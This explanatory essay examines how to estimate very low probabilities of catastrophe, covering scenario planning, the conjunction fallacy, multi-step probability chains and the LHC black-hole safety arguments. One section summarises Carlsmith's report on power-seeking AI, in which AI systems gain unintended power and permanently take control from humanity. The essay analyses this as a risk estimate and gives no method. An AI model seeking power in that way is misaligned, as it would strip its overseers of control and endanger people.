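The group can then look for plans that work in all four futures. The exercise can be large. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how about 25 managers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce studied a wide range of topics before a three-day workshop on what might affect the company by 2040.

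None of the eight steps produces a probability. The four futures need not be equally likely, and they do not cover everything that could happen. The group builds them from forces it has already thought of, so an unlisted pathway is missing from all four unless the group thinks of it during the discussion.

### Why added detail makes a story more convincing

An event is always at least as likely as the same event combined with another. Every flood caused by an earthquake is also a flood, so "a flood" must be at least as likely as "an earthquake that causes a flood". People who judge the combination to be more likely commit the conjunction fallacy.

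The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments in 1983. The most famous concerned Linda, an outspoken woman who had worried about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

They also tested scenarios about the following year. They questioned 245 students in Canada in April 1982 and 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July. Half of each group estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and the other half estimated the probability of that outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of the estimates.

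| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Analysts | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Analysts | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

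The causal link seems to matter a lot. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead combined one man's heart attack with another man's age, which could not help explain it, only 29% made the corresponding mistake.

People also commit the conjunction fallacy when the word "probability" is not used. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared when a die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times. One sequence was made by adding a green to the start of another, so it could not appear unless the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

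The diplomatic example is the most troubling for anyone estimating a very low probability. The analysts' estimate more than tripled when the question named a cause, even though the longer description covered fewer possible events and so could not be more probable than the outcome alone. According to support theory, naming the cause gives the outcome more support. But the results do not show that 0.14% was the better estimate. The analysts who saw only the outcome may have forgotten about Poland, and a reminder could have given them a good reason to raise their estimate.

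This suggests a simple check for scenario exercises. Participants who have just estimated the probability of a detailed scenario should also estimate the probability of its outcome from any cause. If the second estimate is lower, at least one of the two is wrong.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

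Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. A scenario exercise can therefore raise some estimates connected with its story without raising all of them.

### Scenarios and confidence

Advocates of scenario planning hope that seeing several futures will make people less sure of any single forecast. The evidence is mixed. In experiments Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students estimated quantities such as a company's market share, giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But there was no control group, so some of the change may have come from making the estimates a second time.

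Ranges can also shrink. In a note to the 1995 MIT Sloan Management Review article, Schoemaker reports that this sometimes happened when he asked people to give reasons for extreme outcomes. They found the reasons hard to believe, and then judged the outcomes less likely than before. A scenario exercise about catastrophe could have the same effect. If participants can think of only far-fetched pathways to the catastrophe, they may dismiss the catastrophe itself.

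Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or, as a control, none, then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

The two studies may contradict each other less than they seem to. Kuhn and Sniezek measured how confident people felt separately from the ranges they gave, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty. Someone may give a wider range and still feel more confident in the forecast, perhaps because the scenario has made the subject more familiar.

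Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students, in workshops where American transport agencies were choosing investments for the next 30 years. At a seaport, experts said whether the agency should make each of 15 investments and how sure they were. Between the first questionnaire and the last, 70% of their judgements changed, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%.

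The experts' recommendations for the real future depended partly on which scenario they had read, even though they knew it was only one of several. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, except that they balanced the types of organisation the experts came from. After working with a single scenario, experts revised many of their recommendations. When an investment was useful in the assigned scenario, 63% of the revisions favoured it, and when it was wasteful, 69% went against it.

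A scenario exercise might do better if it asked for more extreme outcomes. Derbyshire and colleagues gave 264 people with university degrees the current median British house price, £264,244, and a diagram of the forces behind house prices. They then asked them for a high and a low price a year ahead that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The table shows the average gap between the two prices.

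| Wording | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |

The standard method uses the word "plausible", which widened the range much less than "surprising" did. In a parallel task about monthly COVID-19 deaths, the range for "plausible" was not reliably wider than for "probable". The range for "surprising" was wider on average, but mainly because a few people gave enormous figures. The experiment measured how wide the ranges were, not whether they contained the true value, but it suggests that a group asked for plausible extremes will stay close to what it already considers probable.

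### When the futures add up to more than 100%

Philip Tetlock ran scenario exercises with experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts estimated the probabilities of different political futures, including Quebec leaving Canada. They then worked through more detailed scenarios for each possibility and estimated again. Only one of the futures could happen, but the new probabilities added up to far more than 100%.

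The exercises had the largest effect on the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their willingness to consider other possibilities made scenarios more persuasive to them. Each story seemed reasonable on its own, so they raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

Rescaling the estimates to add up to 100% does not correct the error. Suppose an expert correctly gives the status quo 90% and three alternatives a combined 10%. After reading a detailed story about each alternative, the expert still gives the status quo 90% but gives each alternative 20%, for a total of 150%. Dividing every estimate by 1.5 brings the total to 100%, but it lowers the status quo from the correct 90% to 60%.

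### Does scenario work improve forecasts?

In the Good Judgment Project, which won the intelligence tournaments, researchers randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes two, each lasting less than an hour a year. One taught probabilistic reasoning, and the other taught scenario development, in which forecasters questioned their assumptions, identified driving forces and considered the best and worst cases. In the project's first-year results, published in 2014, both groups were more accurate than untrained forecasters, and training in probabilistic reasoning helped more.

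This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can improve forecasts, but the training also taught people that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 100%. That rule guards against the error in Tetlock's exercises, and the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the scenarios rather than the rule.

Scenarios made forecasts worse in another controlled experiment. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for six products and asked them to forecast the next week. The researchers had generated the figures at random around a constant average of 125 units, so they knew the best possible forecast. Some students also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

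Students without scenarios missed the best forecast by 17 units on average, and those with scenarios by 23 or 24. A standard forecasting program missed it by 11. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that students favoured whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales, discounted the other, and so mistook random variation for a trend.

The scenarios did not correct overconfidence either. For the more variable products, sales typically differed from the average by about 25 units, but the students' answers implied a typical difference of only 5 or 6, with or without scenarios.

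Evidence from real organisations is weaker still. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, found strong support for training forecasters and for statistical models, but little beyond anecdotes for foresight methods, which include scenario planning. One study it covers compared 70 companies' foresight practices in 2008 with their profitability in 2015. Companies whose practices matched their needs averaged 16%, against 10% for companies that did somewhat too little or too much. Foresight may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies might be both more profitable and better at choosing how much planning to do.

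Researchers have also done little to compare scenarios with forecasts as aids to decisions, as Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Given this lack of evidence, nobody can justify a probability of catastrophe, high or low, by saying that it came out of a scenario exercise, although scenario planning may still be useful.

### Multiplying the steps of one pathway

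Breaking a pathway into steps and multiplying their probabilities avoids the conjunction fallacy, because each new step can only lower the result. But the result can be misleadingly low if the assessor treats it as the probability of the outcome from any cause, rather than from that pathway alone.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report concerns AI systems that can make plans, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks. Carlsmith considered whether such systems would gain power in ways nobody intended and permanently deprive humanity of control by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

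| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
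| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Carlsmith rounded the product of the step probabilities to 5%, and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The product can double without a large change to any one step. Replacing 65% with 75%, 80% with 92% and 40% with 46% wherever they appear raises it to 10.4%.

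The product also rises as early steps happen. If the first two had happened and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the product would be 9.9%. A low product may therefore reflect doubt about when a technology will arrive more than confidence that it will be safe.

Reviewers who considered the same six steps reached very different probabilities. In the reviews Carlsmith published, the philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, while Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated at least 77%. Superforecasters who later reviewed the report gave a lower overall probability than Carlsmith did. Breaking the argument into steps shows where people disagree, but it does not show who is right.

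### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the misuse of estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 article about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and suggested a chance of about 50% at each, which gives an overall chance of about 1.6%.

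A single result cannot show that 1.6% was wrong, but Yudkowsky identifies three ways in which such estimates tend to come out too low.

- People do not adjust the later steps enough. If Trump survived the first three stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chance at the fourth should have been well above 50%.
- People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. Ten steps that are each 99% likely have a product of 90%, but someone who cautiously gives each of them 80% gets 11%.
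- The outcome may not require every step. A candidate can stumble at one stage and still win, and a catastrophe can come about in a way that bypasses a step on the list.

Soares makes a related argument that AI could end in disaster in many separate ways, whereas a good outcome requires several things to go right. For example, researchers must solve the technical problem, and the organisations that build the systems must use the solution. On this view, an assessor should multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival instead of those of the steps to disaster.

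An assessor who tends to give 80% to whatever the question mentions can reach either a fairly low or a high estimate of catastrophe, depending on whether the question lists steps towards it or conditions for avoiding it. Six steps at 80% each give the catastrophe a probability of 26%. Six conditions at 80% each give a 26% chance of avoiding it, and so a 74% probability of catastrophe. Soares's approach needs the same scrutiny as Carlsmith's, because some of the conditions for survival may also be unnecessary or tend to be met together.

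It is correct to multiply the probabilities of the steps, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Splitting a step into smaller ones does not lower the product if the assessor does it correctly. For example, a step with a 40% chance might become one with a 50% chance followed by one with an 80% chance, and the product is still 40%. But an assessor who automatically gives every step 40% can make the product as low as they like by adding steps, and ten steps give about 1 in 9,500.

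Defenders of the method can also cite the conjunction experiments, which show that people find detailed stories too convincing. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps reminds people how many things have to happen. The objection about alternative pathways is weaker when each step is broad. Carlsmith's fourth step, for example, does not specify which system causes the damage or how, so it already includes many pathways. The objection applies fully only where a catastrophe of the kind being estimated could happen without one of the steps. Even then, the 5% remains a valid estimate for pathways that include all six.

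### One chain and several

For example, a town might draw its water from a reservoir and have a backup pipeline from a neighbouring town. In any year there is a 20% chance of a severe drought, a severe drought has a 50% chance of emptying the reservoir, and the pipeline is unavailable 20% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a 2% chance that the town runs dry.

But a drought affects the neighbouring town too. If the pipeline has a 60% chance of being unavailable when a drought has emptied the reservoir, the chain has a probability of 6%.

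The town can also lose the reservoir through contamination, which has a 5% chance each year, or a fire at the pumping station, which has an 8% chance. Suppose these are independent of each other and of droughts. The pipeline is unavailable in 60% of the years when drought empties the reservoir (10% of all years) and in 20% of other years, which makes 24% of years overall. The chance that contamination occurs in a year when the pipeline is unavailable is therefore 1.2%, and the chance that a fire does is 1.9%.

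| Included in the estimate | Chance that the town runs dry |
|---|---|
| Drought, with the pipeline's usual failure rate | 2% |
| Drought, with the pipeline's failure rate in a drought | 6% |
| All three chains, simply added up | 9.1% |
| All three chains, with overlaps counted once | 8.3% |

Adding the probabilities of the three chains gives too high a total, because a year in which two of them happen is counted twice. The correct total is the 6% from drought plus the chance that drought does not affect the reservoir but contamination or fire occurs while the pipeline is unavailable. The chance of contamination, fire or both is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or 12.6%, so the second part is 0.9 × 0.126 × 0.2, or 2.3%.

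The first estimate was too low by a factor of four, although its arithmetic was correct. Two thirds of the error came from using the wrong figure for the pipeline, and the rest came from leaving out other causes. An engineer who assumed that all three chains were independent might estimate too high a probability in a town where safety inspections prevent both contamination and fires.

### Joining scenarios and forecasts

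The historian and policy researcher J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed in 2020 that governments combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners would write several long-range scenarios, then identify near-term events that would be more likely if the world were heading toward one scenario rather than another. Forecasters would estimate the chances of these events in clusters of short-range questions. As the answers came in, policymakers could see which scenario the world seemed to be approaching.

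Suppose a scenario has a 5% chance, and a certain trade dispute has a 60% chance of occurring if the world is heading towards it and a 20% chance otherwise. If the dispute occurs, Bayes's theorem raises the scenario's probability to

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

If the scenario's probability had started at 1 in 10,000, the same event would raise it only to about 3 in 10,000. The questions can show whether a danger is growing, but someone still has to supply the starting probability and judge how strongly each event is linked to the scenario. Like other early-warning questions, these miss pathways that nobody has listed.

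### Plans that do not need an agreed probability

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for "deep uncertainty", where the people involved cannot agree on how likely future events are or what a policy would do. Analysts use it to look for a plan that performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of possible futures. They simulate each plan in many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it.

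The review by fp21 describes an early study of how to cut greenhouse gas emissions while supporting economic growth. The analysts considered a carbon tax and a subsidy for low-carbon technology. They varied 30 inputs, such as the cost of solar power, to create 1,611 futures. The carbon tax was worthwhile in all of them, and the subsidy was worthwhile except in those where climate change did little harm and new technology spread easily.

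The method reduced the number of inputs that needed probabilities from thirty to two. The analysts had to judge only how likely it was that climate change would do little harm and that technology would spread easily, rather than assign a probability to each of the 1,611 futures. They concluded that the combination of tax and subsidy was more likely to meet the goals.

A similar approach can make a dispute about catastrophe more manageable. Suppose a food reserve costs $2 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of losses in a catastrophe. On those figures alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. People who estimate 1% and 20% can agree to buy it without settling their disagreement. Someone who estimates 1 in a million would refuse, so the argument can focus on whether there are good reasons to believe the chance is below 0.2%.

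Scenario planning itself may encourage people to choose more adaptable plans. In another of the workshops that Phadnis and colleagues studied, 27 experts at a federal transport agency recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. There was no control group, but this change is closer to what Wack wanted from scenarios than a change in probabilities would be.

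Simulations cannot include a pathway that nobody has thought of, so a plan that succeeds in all 1,611 simulated futures may still fail in one that was left out. Planners can reduce this weakness by preparing for harmful effects instead of particular causes. A food reserve would help whether smoke, volcanic ash or a crop disease had ruined the harvest. But to decide how large the reserve should be, planners still need some idea of how likely a ruined harvest is.

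## The chance that the analysis behind a low number is wrong

For some dangers, scientists can calculate a probability from physics or historical records instead of judging how plausible a story sounds. The results can be as low as 1 in a billion, far lower than a forecasting record could support. But the chance that the calculation contains a mistake may be much larger than the calculated probability.

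Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument behind an estimate is sound. A safety report can give only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that a reader needs is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

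Suppose a report gives a risk of 1 in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw. The overall risk then depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Certain | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
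| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 as their example, which makes the risk 1,000 times what the report calculated. Even if a more refined calculation had given 1 in a trillion, the reader's figure would still be about 1 in a million.

The formula also applies to high estimates. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 99.9999%, a 1 in 1,000 chance that its analysis is flawed could lower that to about 99.9%. Estimates near 50% hardly change.

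The paper's argument might also be wrong. Ord and colleagues reply that even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the report's estimate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

An astronomer who estimates whether an asteroid will hit the Earth needs a theory (Newton's mechanics), a model (which bodies to include, and their positions and speeds) and calculations. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are accurate enough for the purpose and the calculations are correct. Ord and colleagues therefore split *P*(*A*) into three factors:

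*P*(*A*) = *P*(theory adequate) × *P*(model adequate, given the theory) × *P*(calculations correct).

If these are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of failing.

Each kind of error has happened before. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

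To estimate how common such errors are, Ord and colleagues looked for fields where someone had counted them. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 articles in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results were flawed. Hospital staff gave the wrong drug dose about 1 to 2% of the time.

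From these figures, they consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. The chance of at least one mistake grows with the length of the argument. One estimate of the risk from a particle collider took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

These rates are at best a rough guide to the reliability of a safety report. Physicists with months to check their work should make fewer slips than staff on a busy hospital ward, and many of the errors in the journals were rounding or copying mistakes that may not have changed any conclusion. But retractions miss flaws nobody noticed, and people who want a particular answer may stop looking for mistakes once they reach it. The figures make it hard to believe that a complex argument has only a 1 in a billion chance of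 being wrong, but we can't tell from them whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008 at CERN, near Geneva, and collides protons. Critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Another fear was that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A third was vacuum decay, in which a bubble of space in a lower energy state would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

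*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how physicists have changed their reasons for dismissing the risk that a collider could make a dangerous black hole. In 1999, during a controversy about an American collider called RHIC, they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, a larger collider at CERN, might make them if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which no experiment has confirmed. A pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it in 2004, and CERN commissioned a safety argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

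That argument relies on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide with planets and stars. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. These collisions are equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times, and they have not destroyed the Earth.

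However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore examines white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast black holes. In its analysis, a black hole could endanger the Earth only if every statement in the left column of the table were true.

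| What would have to be true | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| The LHC can make black holes | This requires extra dimensions that make gravity strong at tiny distances |
| The black holes do not evaporate | This contradicts basic principles of quantum mechanics |
| They lose their electric charge | The process that removes charge depends on principles like those behind evaporation, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun |
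| They grow fast enough to matter | This requires the extra dimensions to affect gravity beyond about 20 nanometres |
| White dwarfs survive them | In the cases dangerous to the Earth, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see |

The last two rows together cover every case. If the extra dimensions affect gravity only below 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to consume the Earth. The survival of white dwarfs rules out every case above about 1.5 nanometres. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that this part of the argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs.

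Johnson reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. This was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes, not the chance of a disaster. Using it to estimate the chance of a disaster requires the astrophysics to be right, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake there would be 10³⁷ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

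Ord and colleagues praised the thoroughness of this work but did not think it settled the matter. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion people are at risk, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

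### Mistakes in earlier collider safety arguments

Earlier arguments about colliders are probably a better guide to the error rate than medical retractions are. In 1999 two groups of physicists calculated upper limits on the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC. Kent (2003) shows in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that both groups misinterpreted their results.

Dar and colleagues used the rarity of exploding stars to put the risk of RHIC destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion a year, and wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. If the yearly risk were at that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be 63%.

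Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival of 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays to limit the chance of a disaster at RHIC. On their most cautious assumptions, the limit was about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten planned years, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suggests how they may have gone wrong. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be extremely unlikely. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays should have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly evidence against a risk that size. Busza and colleagues later withdrew the comment.

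Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found another gap. The Earth's survival, like humanity's, is biased evidence, because only a surviving planet has observers. Other planets and old stars avoid most of this bias, but they are less help with vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light gives no warning. So Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that accelerators pose a risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

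Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction also contained an error. If planets face a constant risk after they form, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the risk. This objection is weaker against vacuum decay, because a bubble would also prevent later planets from forming. But Kent also pointed out that more cautious assumptions about how natural collisions compare with those in accelerators would weaken the limit a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 billion. In 2015 Kent corrected a factor-of-two error in the 2003 paper.

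Critics found errors in several of the main arguments within a few years. Some were errors of interpretation that did not affect the calculations, but 1 in 1,000 still looks too low for the chance that such an argument contains a flaw of some kind.

### Several arguments or one better argument

Suppose a safety argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and years of checking would reduce this to 1 in 1,000. If we instead added two more arguments, each also with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the three failed independently, the chance that all of them were wrong would be 1 in a million. For this reason, Ord and colleagues commend Giddings and Mangano for combining separate arguments about evaporation, electric charge and the survival of stars.

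The gain shrinks quickly if the arguments can fail together. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that would undermine all three, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 1,000, and adding more arguments of the same kind won't bring it below that. Kent points out that the limits from astronomy also depend on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could weaken both kinds of argument.

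People who review their own work may also repeat their mistakes. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked in its theory division, and one of them was Mangano, whose paper the report relied on. Johnson quotes another, John Ellis, as calling such safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

Independent replication can catch some errors. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) puts the number of cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth at 6 × 10²², about twice the figure that Ellis and colleagues give, so a large error in that step is unlikely. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" that tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. Kent had proposed something similar in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, arguing that even a 1 in a million chance of error is alarming when the whole planet is at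 stake.

### A flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger

The hardest number to supply in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a reader replied with an example about a pink unicorn. Suppose you publish a paper to prove that no pink unicorn will impale you, and 1 in 10,000 papers are wrong. Your chance of impalement is lower than 1 in 10,000, because even if your proof fails, you still have all the ordinary reasons not to expect unicorns.

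Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what this probability is for the LHC, but put the burden of proof on anyone who claims it is very low. Johnson uses error rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 to set a ceiling on the risk, but agrees that a mistaken safety assessment would not mean that the LHC is dangerous. This ceiling matches the top row of the first table, where a flaw makes disaster certain, so it is a poor estimate of the risk.

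The unicorn example suggests that a better starting point is the probability a well-informed person would have given before seeing the argument. Finding an arithmetic error in a proof of safety removes a reason for confidence without adding a reason for fear.

Some flaws, however, make a disaster more likely. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left lithium-7 out of their model, and the lithium-7 made the explosion much larger than they expected. An error in theory can also weaken the ordinary reasons for confidence. If physicists were badly wrong about gravity, we should put less trust in their doubts about dangerous black holes.

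The number also depends on what counts as a flaw. Suppose the white-dwarf argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Even if it is wrong, a disaster would require the LHC to make black holes (say a 1 in 10 chance), the black holes not to evaporate (1 in 1,000) and their charge to disappear (1 in 100). If each of these is the chance given that the argument is wrong and the earlier conditions hold, a wrong argument leaves a 1 in a million chance of disaster, and the overall risk is about 1 in a billion.

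An assessor can count an argument as flawed if any part of it fails, or only if every part fails. The second is much less likely, but a disaster is much more likely if it happens. Either definition works if the assessor uses it for both the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is. It is a mistake to multiply the high chance of some flaw by the high chance of disaster if every part fails. Retraction rates are closer to the chance of some flaw, so an assessor should multiply them by a low chance of disaster.

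Critics found several flaws in the arguments that colliders are safe, and none of the flaws revealed a real danger. This record is compatible with a low chance that a flaw conceals a danger, but it is weak evidence that the chance is tiny. Even if we count five flaws and treat them as independent trials, the 95% upper limit on that chance is about 45%.

### Dropping pencils

If every safety argument has some chance of being wrong, the formula might seem to set a minimum probability for any disaster that anyone can imagine. Another of Schneier's readers, Rob Adams, invented the "pencilet" to make this point. The most stable form of matter is really a pencil, and dropping a pencil hard enough will turn the whole universe into pencils. If physicists have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong about this, and the theory has a 1 in 10 chance of being true if they are wrong, the risk is 1 in 100,000.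 (Adams put the expected deaths in the millions, but with 6 billion people these figures give 60,000.)

Ord and colleagues had anticipated an objection about pencils. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This explains why people can go on dropping pencils, but it does not apply to a story like Adams's, which includes a mechanism that only dropping a pencil would trigger.

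People can invent far more than 100,000 stories about what the universe will turn into, such as spoons or teapots. At most one of these stories can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, and no more than 100,000 of them can have a probability of 1 in 100,000 or higher. Almost all of them must therefore be much less likely. A story deserves a higher probability only if some evidence or theory favors it over the others. The story that the LHC could make microscopic black holes had some support of this kind, because physicists had published theories that allowed it.

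This limit applies to each story separately, so the unlisted pathways together can still have a substantial probability even if each one is extremely unlikely.

A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a large enough imagined disaster would outweigh any tiny probability, so almost everything would be forbidden. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant to the risk from AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence for those probabilities.

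### Limits on the outcome itself

The best support for a very low probability is an argument that the outcome is limited whatever its cause. For example, a watch battery cannot demolish a house because it does not store enough energy. We can know this without listing the ways batteries can fail.

The cosmic-ray argument limits the outcome by counting natural experiments. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to figures from Ellis and colleagues.

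| Where cosmic rays have struck | Equivalent number of LHC programmes | 95% upper limit on the chance of disaster per programme |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| The Sun | 1 billion | 1 in 330 million |
| All stars in the visible Universe | 10³¹ | 3 in 10³¹ |

The Earth's survival alone would provide little reassurance, even if we ignored the fact that we could not have observed its destruction. A 1 in 33,000 chance of killing 6.5 billion people amounts to about 200,000 expected deaths. Evidence from the stars puts a much stricter limit on the probability.

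These limits also cover pathways nobody has thought of, because they depend on what happened to planets and stars, not on what the collisions produced. Ellis and colleagues point out that their method would apply to exotic dangers physicists might propose later.

*Higgs boson cosmology* (2015) soon considered one such proposal, that microscopic black holes from the LHC could trigger vacuum decay. This combined two dangers that the 2008 report had treated separately. The old argument still worked, since more energetic cosmic-ray collisions had not triggered vacuum decay. *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?* (Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues, 2018) later reached the same conclusion about colliders by calculating the process itself.

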